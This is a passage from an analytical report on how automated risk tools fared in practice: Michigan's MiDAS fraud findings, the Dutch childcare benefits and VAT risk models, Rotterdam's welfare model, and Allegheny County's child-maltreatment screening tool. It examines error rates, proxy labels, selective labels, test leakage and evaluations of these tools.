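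Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how the amounts grew. She drew benefits in the first half of 2013, and her former employer objected that she had left voluntarily. An examiner opened a fraud case in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not respond, and a year later the agency found she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The 15% minimum penalty for US unemployment insurance fraud would have been about $1,064. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and ignored letters in her account because she was no longer claiming benefits. That may have been careless, but it was not evidence that she had lied about why she left her job.

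Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency sent its questionnaires and findings to her old address. The state charged her $32,748 and collected $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages. Her case is less clearly a false accusation. She acknowledged reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, and she later admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,794 in a court settlement.

Appeals helped the people who used them, but few did. The state counted 4,955 fraud cases that ended through appeals and 62,784 in which the claimant never appealed, so only about 7% of these cases were appealed. Some people learned of the fraud finding after the appeal deadline, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. Those who did appeal faced a hearing queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015. Carr describes claimants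 who lost homes and cars, went bankrupt or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease.

### Records that MiDAS could not read

A sound rule can still give a wrong answer if the records it needs are missing. A Detroit Free Press investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found signs that the agency had failed to transfer some data from the old mainframe to MiDAS and had corrupted or lost other data. One claimant, Robert Kester, had accurately told the agency in August 2013 that he had quit his job. MiDAS went live less than two months later and accused him of fraud. A judge threw out the finding in April 2014 and blamed a "glitch", and the agency's representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud.

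MiDAS also could not read forms that claimants posted or faxed, because the agency scanned them into a separate filing system. It could therefore treat claimants who had replied as if they had not. In January 2015 a judge reversed a fraud finding against Nathan Gazza of Marquette for this reason.

CSG had reported both problems in 2014. In May it warned that staff working on cases transferred from the mainframe often could not find the original documents. In September it reported that tasks related to old cases made up a third of the agency's workload and that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a transfer fault when the Free Press asked in 2017. The judges' decisions are good evidence that missing data caused some false findings, but they don't show how many of the thousands of reversals were due to missing data.

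### How often was MiDAS wrong?

Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93%. They differ mainly because they cover different cases.

| Share not upheld | Cases covered | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Fraud findings that went to judges | Claimants appealed |
| 93% | More than 20,000 findings made by computer alone | The agency's first review, in 2016 |
| 47.5% | 14,454 findings with some staff involvement | The part of the second review finished by May 2017 |
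| 85% | 40,195 findings made by computer alone | All such cases without an appeal |
| 44% | 22,589 findings with some staff involvement | All such cases without an appeal |

The 92% comes from a February 2016 state audit. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges upheld 8% of fraud findings and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. A finding that a judge sends back is not necessarily wrong. People who appeal are also more likely to have a good case, and they can bring new facts to the hearing. This selection may have mattered less than expected, though, because the agency itself reversed 85% of the computer's findings against people who had not appealed.

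Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the 93% came from re-examining some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged, and the Associated Press (2017) specified that it applied to the computer's decisions. The 47.5% comes from an interim count of cases involving staff, published in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, 85% and 44%. The agency overturned 43,928 findings in total, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

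The interim and final figures are compatible. If the roughly 20,000 computer-made findings reviewed in 2016 all belong to the final 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 77% of the remainder to reach 85% overall. By the same reasoning, it reversed about 38% of the staff-involved findings it reviewed after May 2017. The final figures are the best to use because they cover every case without an appeal.

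According to the agency's final review, in most reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, MiDAS was often right that something was wrong with a claim but wrong about why. But in 72% of the reversals in the interim count, the original finding had rested on averaged wages, and the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Averaging was also a way of establishing that there had been an overpayment at all, so without weekly wages nobody can tell whether each of these people was overpaid or claimed correctly.

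The lower reversal rate for staff-involved findings is weak evidence that human review nearly halved the errors, because MiDAS may have passed different kinds of cases to investigators, and staff who decided cases used the same logic trees. The label "staff involvement" is also doubtful. An agency witness told the court that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the system had logged each step as automatic, and the steps occurred seconds apart, between 8 pm and 1 am.

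All of the reviews covered only people whom the agency had accused, so they cannot be used to measure recall. They also counted cases, and one person could have several. The figure of 34,000 falsely accused people that Charette and others use matches 85% of 40,195 cases, so it is a count of cases rather than people.

### Warnings, audits and lawsuits

The agency had reason to doubt MiDAS more than a year before it turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Judges were throwing out findings by spring 2014. Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", although the court could not tell which director had received it. Moffet-Massey stopped the automatic findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

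MiDAS brought in money. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. An agency that judged MiDAS by its revenue would have counted the false findings as a success until it had to pay refunds.

The state's auditors criticised the agency twice in early 2016. The February audit included the 8% figure for appeals. In April, auditors found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The US Department of Labor had already ruled in November 2015 that automatic fraud findings broke federal regulations. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a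 computer.

Three lawsuits followed, mostly about whether people had a fair chance to respond. In the first, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automatic findings. In the second, Cahoo and four other claimants sued agency officials and the contractors. The district court ruled in 2021 that the questionnaires had not told people enough about the accusation, and it let claims continue against the contractors FAST and CSG and the officials Moffet-Massey and Geskey. In 2023 an appeals court granted the two officials immunity, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The judges reasoned that the remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and that no clearly established law made those procedures inadequate. They did not decide whether the procedures were constitutional.

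The third case, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, produced the largest payment. A state appeals court dismissed it in July 2017 because the claimants had missed a deadline, and they appealed to the Michigan Supreme Court. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 before any legal costs. The settlement was separate from the $20.8 million in refunds the agency announced in 2017 after reviewing its findings.

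### How the Dutch model chose whom to check

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from 33.3% for high-income families to 96% for low-income ones. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so honest parents can easily end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check.

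Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model in detail, based largely on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, a much broader category than fraud. Developers built it by comparing past applications that the tax authority had classed as correct or incorrect. It added up points for several dozen risk factors to produce each applicant's risk score. It was "self-learning", meaning it could adjust itself as new results came in without a programmer changing it.

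The Dutch authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster. Parents lost their payments as soon as the model selected them, before anyone had established that something was wrong. The model was formally a decision-support tool, but officials were not told why a score was high, so they had little basis for dismissing the suspicion. In Michigan, the computer often made the final decision.

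One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that using citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this, because the factor separated applicants by nationality even though it treated all foreign nationalities alike. Amnesty's description of the model's design does not list income as a factor, but income strongly affected how much a selected family could lose.

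Amnesty found that the tax authority had not assessed the human rights risks before it started using the model. As with MiDAS, no accuracy test from before launch is known. The developers could have tested the model on past cases, but the recorded answers came from the authority's own decisions. If officials had treated a missing signature as seriously as an invented child, the model would have learned to look for both.

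### From a missing signature to full repayment

A test of the model's accuracy might not have revealed the worst of the danger, because much of the harm followed from correct flags. A model would be correct to flag a childcare contract with a missing signature, but under the authority's rules, that error was enough for it to reclaim all the benefits a family had received and stop future payments. The authority could do the same if the family paid its own share of the childcare cost late or not in full.

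In a hypothetical example, two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year, and each pays €80 too little of its own share.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Share paid by the state | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Shortfall in the family's own payment | €80 | €80 |
| Benefit the authority could reclaim | €11,520 | €3,996 |

The low-income family would owe 144 times its shortfall, almost three times what the high-income family would owe for the same mistake. The authority could also impose a fine of up to 100% of the amount it regarded as fraud, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023).

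Further rules made such debts harder to repay. If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking and did not let the parent repay in instalments. It used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. Both families in the example would exceed the €3,000 threshold.

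Parents who asked what they had done wrong often received no answer, so they could not correct a mistake or show that they hadn't made one. The authority also had a financial reason to continue, because it had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble, but those responsible took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem.

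### Was the algorithm the main cause?

Amnesty's report focuses on the algorithm but describes it as a small but important part of the scandal, which is a narrower claim than the report's title suggests. Short accounts often present the algorithm as the cause. Bouwmeester's summary comes close to this, describing an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds.

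The best argument that the model played a large role in the failure is that it determined which families came under suspicion, partly by nationality. Being selected was enough to stop a family's payments. Other families might have made the same mistake and never heard about it.

However, the policy appears to predate the model. The government began tightening enforcement in 2011, and Bouwmeester dates the first wrongful fraud labels to 2012, a year before the authority adopted the model. Officials also selected people by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The repayment rules applied regardless of how the authority had identified an applicant.

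A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, examined fraud policy well beyond childcare benefits and criticised the government, parliament and the courts. Bouwmeester likewise argues that weak checks by parliament and the courts helped cause and prolong the scandal.

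The wider account fits the evidence better. Under the same rules, officials would still have ruined families over small mistakes without the model, although perhaps different families and fewer of them. If the rules had been proportionate, a parent flagged by the model might only have had to send in a missing signature or pay back €80. Discrimination by nationality would have been wrong in either case, and it is the part of the scandal most directly attributable to the model. To measure the model's share of the harm more exactly, investigators would need to know how many victims were selected by the model and how many manually by officials. Amsterdam's later effort to build a fairer tool dealt mainly with how a city selects people, which was only part of what had gone wrong nationally.

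### How many people were victims?

The number of victims is still in dispute. Bouwmeester's figure of 26,000 is an estimate of how many people were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. By mid-2021, according to Amnesty, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Eventually, 44,000 people received compensation.

*Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say at least 20,000 of those 44,000 were not victims. The dispute is about parents who qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. The authority's records show that many of them did get a letter, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. The finance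 ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It replied that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because officials widely assumed the records were incomplete.

Subtracting 20,000 from 44,000 leaves about 24,000, close to the earlier estimate of 26,000, but the two numbers use different definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. Parents who got a letter had a chance to respond, but they could still have faced an unreasonable demand for repayment. None of these figures measures the model's errors, because they include people whom officials selected without it and leave out people it flagged who suffered no lasting harm.

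### A risk model that worked at the same tax authority

The same tax authority also had good results with a fairly simple risk model that selected businesses' value added tax (VAT) refund claims for inspectors to check. The share of returns found to contain errors rose from 17% to 34%, which brought in about €60 million a year in extra tax, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019).

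The gain mattered because the authority identified about a million possible errors in tax returns each year but had enough staff to check only about 350,000. A second model, for personal income tax, was less effective because it could identify a suspicious return but not where the error was likely to be, so inspectors had to check the whole return by hand. Comparing only the two models' accuracy could have missed this difference.

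The auditors found no sign of unethical profiling in either model, though they did not examine the childcare benefits model. But they found that both models selected only returns that seemed to declare too little tax and ignored people who had declared too much. This went against the authority's policy, and the responsible minister promised to change it.

The VAT result compares the share of errors found under the old and new approaches, so other changes in how inspectors worked could account for part of the rise. It also doesn't measure how many errors the model missed. The auditors reported results from use but no earlier benchmark to compare them with, so neither the model's success nor MiDAS's failure establishes whether a benchmark can predict field performance.

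About two-thirds of the returns that inspectors checked under the VAT model had no error, roughly the same share as in the UK's housing benefit reviews. Michigan's agency later upheld 56% of its fraud findings in cases that staff had worked on, which is a better rate on paper. But a wrong finding in Michigan could leave a person owing five times the disputed benefit, whereas a wrong flag from the VAT model led an inspector to check a return.

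## What can historical case records not show a tester?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested its tool on old cases, which Michigan and the Dutch tax authority apparently did not do. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports about children. Its developers first put its AUC at about 0.77, which was too high because information from the test cases had leaked into the tool's development. Even the corrected figure measures how well the tool predicts foster care placement rather than maltreatment, and it covers only children whom the county chose to investigate.

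### How the tool scores a report

State law requires an investigation when a report to the county's hotline alleges abuse or severe neglect. Staff choose whether to investigate or dismiss other reports, and the tool has supported this choice since August 2016. Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff dismissed 52% of these other reports, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

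The software gathers county records on everyone named in the report and gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of past cases, and 20 marks the highest predicted risk. Staff see only the highest score of any child in the report. In the first version, one formula estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and another estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it did not. The developers tried more than 800 variables and kept 112, including earlier reports, time in jail, public benefits and mental health treatment. They left out the allegation itself, which staff were already judging.

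Version 2 replaced this tool in December 2018. It predicts only foster care placement, and it accounts for the allegation, as hotline staff had asked. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains that the county dropped the other formula partly because a high score could reflect frequent calls about the same issue in a custody dispute.

### Foster care placement as a proxy for harm

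The developers wanted to predict serious harm but had no good record of it. In almost five years of data, they found only 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a report. The county's findings on whether maltreatment had occurred meant little for the less severe reports. Foster care placement was common enough to predict. Within two years, 13% of children in investigated reports were placed, as were 5% of those in dismissed reports, presumably after someone reported them again.

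Placement is a proxy label for harm, and the two can differ. Two children might be in equal danger, but a judge sends one to foster care while the other moves in with a grandmother by private agreement and never appears in the placement records.

The county argues in its defence that placement is "reasonably independent" of its child welfare system. A judge makes the decision, and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include several of the developers, adds that hotline staff do not decide placements, so they can't make a prediction come true just by agreeing with it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services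 (2024) also defines the target by the judge's order to remove a child.

The reply is that a judge normally rules only on cases that the agency has investigated and brought to court. The developers' 2017 report itself described placement as a sign that child protection workers had been worried enough to remove the child. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, cite earlier research suggesting that a caseworker's opinion of risk may explain most of the variation in which children agencies remove. The reply is more convincing than the defence because the label still depends on the agency's choices, even though judges can block a removal.

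Historical records limit tests for racial bias. Using a close copy of the tool's first version, Chouldechova and colleagues found that about 50% of Black children with a score of 20 entered foster care, compared with 30% of white children. The tool may have overstated the risk to white children, or the child welfare system may have removed Black children more readily at the same level of danger. Placement records can't show which explanation is right, and a tool that predicted every placement correctly would reproduce any bias in them.

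### What the hospital records confirmed

The developers compared the score with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh to check whether it reflected more than the agency's behaviour. About a quarter of the 64,371 children named in reports had visited the hospital. The developers grouped children by the highest placement score each had received.

| Reason for hospital visit | Score 1 | Score 20 | Ratio |
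|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm or suicide (ages 7–17) | 0.03% | 0.65% | 21 |
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | 17 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

Hospital staff recorded these injuries, so the results are evidence that high scores reflect real trouble in children's lives. The ratio is also much larger for assaults than for falls, as one would hope.

The results are weaker evidence that the tool predicts maltreatment. Young people harm themselves for many reasons, and the first version used mental health records, which could help predict self-harm in children who had not been mistreated. The 21-fold ratio also depends on very few cases. If a twentieth of the children had a highest score of 1, then 0.03% of that group is about one child, and a second case would have halved the ratio. The assault figures are more reliable because they rest on more cases, roughly six children against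 100 under the same assumption.

Another weakness is that some injuries came before the score and may even have prompted the report, because the hospital records began in 2002 and the reports in 2010. However, when the developers used only scores from the two years before a hospital visit, the average score was still higher for assaults (15.0) than for accidental falls (12.0).

For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues also found that the odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. They used cancer as a control, since a tool for detecting abuse should not predict it. The odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, which could be chance, and they concluded that the tool was identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

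The figures by race don't fully support that conclusion. Among non-Black children, the ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95% range 1.16 to 2.43), slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injuries. In this group, high scores may partly have identified families who used this hospital more. No version of the hospital check could show where the county should set its cut-off, or whether an investigation would prevent the injuries.

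### Children with no known outcome

The placement formula predicts what will happen to a child if the county investigates a report. If staff dismiss the report, nobody observes that outcome, a problem known as selective labels. Chouldechova and colleagues had 76,964 records, one for each child in each report, but could train and test their models on only the 46,503 from investigated reports. Hotline staff need a score for every report before they decide whether to investigate it.

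Let *F* = 1 if the tool flags a report, *T* = 1 if staff investigate it, and *Y*₁ = 1 if the child would enter foster care within two years of an investigation. The agency wants to know the precision among all flagged reports, P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *F* = 1). The test measures the precision among flagged reports that staff investigated, P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *F* = 1, *T* = 1). The two are equal only if, among flagged reports, the choice to investigate was unrelated to *Y*₁. But staff are supposed to pick the children in most danger, and if they do this well, the two will differ.

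Suppose a county has 1,000 old reports, and staff are good at spotting dangerous situations among high-scoring families but no better than chance among low-scoring ones.

| Score | Investigated | Placed | Dismissed | Would have been placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 200 | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Low | 200 | 10 | 400 | 20 |

A tester who sees only the investigated reports calculates a precision of 100 ÷ 200 = 50%, a recall of 100 ÷ 110 = 91% and an AUC of 0.78. For all 1,000 reports, the precision is 120 ÷ 400 = 30%, the recall is 120 ÷ 150 = 80% and the AUC is 0.74.

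The error can also go the other way. Suppose the same 150 children are at risk, but staff investigate a random selection of the high-scoring families and find every endangered child in the low-scoring ones. The investigated reports then include 60 placements from the high-scoring group and 30 from the low-scoring group. The tester calculates a recall of 67% and an AUC of 0.61, even though the tool is as good as before. More records of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

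In Allegheny, staff dismissed reports about some children but investigated new reports about the same children soon afterward. Chouldechova and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that their models still performed well on these cases. This is mildly reassuring, but children who are quickly reported again may differ from those who aren't, and the researchers called for considerably more work.

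### Estimating what would have happened

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose that a screening tool should predict the outcome if nobody investigates, which they call *Y*₀. Past outcomes are a poor guide to this, since some families did well only because an investigation brought them help. A model fitted to all past outcomes would treat such families as low-risk, and staff who trusted it would dismiss the next report about them.

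The researchers built two models from more than 30,000 Allegheny reports, neither of which was the county's own tool. They trained the "observational" model on all the reports and the "counterfactual" model only on dismissed ones. Both predicted whether someone would report the child again within six months. The researchers could not use placement to estimate *Y*₀ because they observed placement only for children the county had investigated.

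Testing the models was harder than building them, since *Y*₀ is unknown for every investigated child. Comparing predictions with whatever happened favours the observational model, because it learned from the same mixture of outcomes. Testing only on dismissed reports leaves out the families that worried staff most. Coston and colleagues therefore used a "doubly robust" estimate, which gives every report a value:

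value = *s* + (1 − *T*) ÷ (1 − *p*) × (*Y* − *s*)

Here *s* is the predicted risk without an investigation, *p* is the estimated chance that staff would investigate such a report, and *Y* is 1 if a new report followed. For an investigated report (*T* = 1), the formula gives *s*. For a dismissed report, it gives *s* plus the prediction's error, which is scaled up because the report also represents similar ones that staff investigated.

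Suppose 400 reports about similar families each have a predicted risk of 0.3, and staff investigated 300 of them. The probability of dismissal, *p*, is then 0.25. Of the 100 dismissed reports, 50 led to a new report, so the true risk without an investigation was 50%. Each investigated report has a value of 0.3. A dismissed report has a value of 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.25 = 3.1 if a new report followed and 0.3 − 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = −0.9 if not. The average is (90 + 155 − 45) ÷ 400 = 0.5, which is the correct rate even though the prediction was wrong and values like 3.1 and −0.9 are not sensible probabilities. The average would also be right if the predictions were correct and *p* was wrong, which is why the method is called doubly robust. A tester can estimate precision by averaging the values of flagged reports.

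Which model looked better depended on the test. The observational model did better when the researchers compared predictions with what had happened, and the two tied on dismissed reports. The counterfactual model did better on the doubly robust estimate. That estimate also showed that the counterfactual model's scores meant much the same for Black and white children, whereas the standard test had suggested a racial disparity.

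Placement data also support the doubly robust result. When the researchers used both models to predict placement, the observational model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring half of reports, it would have missed nearly half of the cases that ended in placement with the observational model and 27% with the counterfactual model.

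The method works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later outcome. Coston and colleagues had the type of allegation and the staff's own ratings of danger, which makes that assumption more plausible, but no test can confirm it. A caller's frightened tone, for example, might have swayed staff without appearing in any record. The method also required a weaker proxy, new reports, which Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped as a target because they were not closely linked to serious abuse. A tester in Allegheny must therefore choose between an outcome that is visible for dismissed reports and one that is closer to serious harm.

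### How test cases leaked into training

If information about the test cases reaches the training process (leakage), the test partly measures how well the model remembers those cases. Chouldechova and colleagues found and corrected leakage in the original Allegheny test.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| First version, original test, with race as a variable | 0.77 |
| First version, original test, without race | 0.76 |
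| Copy of the first version, corrected test | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on all variables, corrected test | 0.70 |
| Version 2 | 0.76 |

The developers had set aside a random 30% of the records for testing. Each record covered one child in one report, and a report covered about two children on average. If a child in the test set had one sibling in the same report, there was a 70% chance that the sibling's record was in the training data. Siblings share parents and much of their history, and they often enter foster care together, so the training data in effect contained part of the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the main cause of the inflated figure. The same child could also appear in both sets through different reports. Vaithianathan and colleagues later wrote that only siblings had been split across the sets, but the 2017 report describes a random split by record, which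 fits Chouldechova and colleagues' 2018 account better.

The developers had also chosen the formula's 71 variables using all the records, before setting any aside for testing. Among 800 worthless variables, roughly 90 would pass the first statistical screen by chance. A stricter second screen removed more, but it used the same records. Variables that passed both by chance would therefore look useful in the test as well.

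The county revised its published AUC to 0.70, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), but this may be too low. Chouldechova and colleagues give 0.70 for a formula that used all the variables. Their copy of the actual tool, which used variables chosen from the training data alone, had an AUC of 0.74. The correction did not change the tool, and they maintain that finding the mistake earlier would not have affected its deployment. But anyone who compared the original 0.77 with accuracy in live use could have mistaken a testing error for a decline. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a 2026 study of medical records, still quotes an older figure of 0.78 for the Allegheny tool.

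The county also expected too much of Version 2. It forecast an AUC of 0.80, the best result among the methods tested in 2018. On the data for Version 2, the method that had achieved that result had an AUC of 0.76, no better than the simpler method the county chose. By then, the developers had removed public benefit records and most mental health records because the current records no longer matched the old ones. In testing, Version 2's high-risk flag had a precision of 48% and a recall of 54%, again among investigated reports only.

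Old case files cause a subtler kind of leakage because they include details that staff entered after the call. The county found that its research data could not reproduce how incomplete a file typically is when hotline staff request a score. Some of the tool's variables also drew on final data tables, but during a call the information was still in temporary tables.

### Records that contain staff opinions

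Staff judgement can shape both the label a tool predicts and the inputs it uses. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. The model learned from people the city had already investigated, as Amsterdam's later did. Its "fraud" label included unintentional violations, and its 315 inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments, some about people's appearance.

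A caseworker who distrusts a claimant may write an unfavourable note, which may lead to an investigation and make the investigator less forgiving of a missing document. A model that predicts findings of fraud from such notes will look accurate on old records, even if it has learned only that caseworkers and investigators tend to agree.

Rotterdam's model did not look accurate even in the city's internal evaluation, which found it 50% better than random selection. If random checks found 20 cases in 100, the model would find 30. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell reviewed the results and called them "essentially random guessing". The city's code included a check of whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city did not use it. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, citing bias that it had found in similar assessments and could not remove.

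Even two records by the same caseworker can disagree. Saxena and colleagues studied about 2,000 cases from Washington State, where investigators wrote case notes and completed a standard risk form that more than 30 states have adopted. Other researchers had already converted the notes into ratings, which Saxena and colleagues compared with the form. The form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 27.2% of cases where they described economic hardship. Conversely, it recorded at least a moderate risk in 45.4% of cases where the notes indicated that the child could protect itself.

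Not all of these mismatches are mistakes. A caseworker might record sexual abuse on the form but describe no continuing risk in the notes, because the main caregiver had acted to protect the child. A developer who used only the forms would miss this explanation, and a test on other forms would not reveal the omission.

Saxena and colleagues also built a model that predicted the form's overall risk rating from its other entries. It correctly identified 80% of the cases with risk and 87% of those without. That would be a respectable benchmark result, but the same caseworker supplied both the rating and most of the entries that predicted it. One of the strongest predictors was how well the parent cooperated with the agency. A parent who argues with a caseworker may be rated as riskier on several items, which would make the overall rating easier to predict without making it more accurate.

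### How a tool in use changes later records

Once staff use a tool, its scores influence which outcomes the agency records. In the earlier example, an investigation would lead to placement for 120 of the 400 high-scoring children and 30 of the 600 low-scoring ones. Suppose staff now follow the tool, investigating all the high-scoring reports and a random 100 of the low-scoring ones. The new records would show 120 placements in the first group and five in the second. From these, a tester would calculate a recall of 96% and an AUC of 0.61, when the true values are 80% and 0.74. The same tool would seem to have improved on recall and worsened on AUC.

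Successful help can make a tool look less accurate. If the county gave the high-scoring families extra support that kept 40 of the 120 children out of foster care, the tester would count those 40 as false alarms, and the tool's recorded precision would fall from 30% to 20%.

Investigations also create new data for the tool to use. Version 2 counts earlier findings of maltreatment and the times the county opened a case for services. An investigation prompted by a high score can therefore change a family's score at the next report, even if nothing at home is different.

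Allegheny does not show the scores to investigators or courts, so a high score cannot directly persuade them to remove a child. But the scores still affect which families they see. Version 2 may strengthen that effect because its default, which staff can override, is to investigate the highest-risk reports and dismiss the lowest-risk ones.

The test of Version 2 avoided this feedback because Vaithianathan and colleagues used reports from April 2010 to July 2014 and followed the children only until July 2016, the month before the first version went live. But the newest of these reports was more than four years old when the county introduced Version 2. The reports also all predated a state law, effective at the end of 2014, that required more people to report suspected abuse and increased the number of reports. Newer records would have reflected this law, but also the influence of the first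 version's scores.

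## What happened when Allegheny's call screeners used the score?

Once Allegheny's hotline staff had the score, they investigated many more of the families it ranked highest and somewhat fewer of the rest. Two evaluations from Stanford University found modest improvements in their decisions. However, the county changed other policies in the same years, and the second evaluation overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. Staff also overrode the tool often, and a software fault gave them some wrong scores for more than two years.

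### When staff see the score

The county's hotline staff, known as call screeners, take a report, look up the people named in it and enter the details. The software produces a score only after they have done this. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) puts the whole process at 25 to 35 minutes on average. The screener recommends investigating or dismissing the report, and a supervisor decides. Before the software launched in August 2016, screeners mainly gathered information for supervisors, so the launch gave them a larger part in the decision as well as a score.

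Only some scores come with a default decision. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes the rules in force since October 2019. If the highest score is 18 or more and any child is 16 or younger, the screen shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, it shows "Low Risk Protocol", and the default is to dismiss. Supervisors can override either default.

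Supervisors often used this power. In the tool's first version, a placement score of 18 or more made investigation the default, but staff investigated only 63% of the 1,494 such reports that Cheng and Chouldechova studied. In 2019 and 2020, they investigated 82% of the children under the High Risk Protocol. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the second includes families with an open case, whose new reports the county had by then begun to investigate almost as a matter of course.

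The tool also had practical problems that stored records had not revealed. For its first four months, the software gave no score if none of the children were in the county's records, even if the parents had a long history there. This mostly affected newborns and babies, who are among the children most at risk. When calls piled up, staff sorted reports informally before anyone had entered the data, and they could dismiss a report before its score appeared. The county brought in data entry specialists in 2018 and pushed for same-day processing in 2019.

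The tool is still in use. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) treats the third version, which staff have used since July 2019, as the latest. On its website, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts a more specific outcome, removal from home by court order.

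### The first Stanford evaluation

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They studied only reports that staff were free to dismiss. They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. The figures below are adjusted for differences between the two groups in age, race, household, neighbourhood poverty and risk score.

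| | Before | After | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations that were accurate | 43.7% | 46.6% | +2.9 (1.0 to 4.8) |
| Dismissals that were accurate | 84.7% | 83.5% | −1.2 (−2.5 to 0.1) |
| Children investigated | 48.8% | 45.7% | −3.1 (−6.5 to 0.4) |

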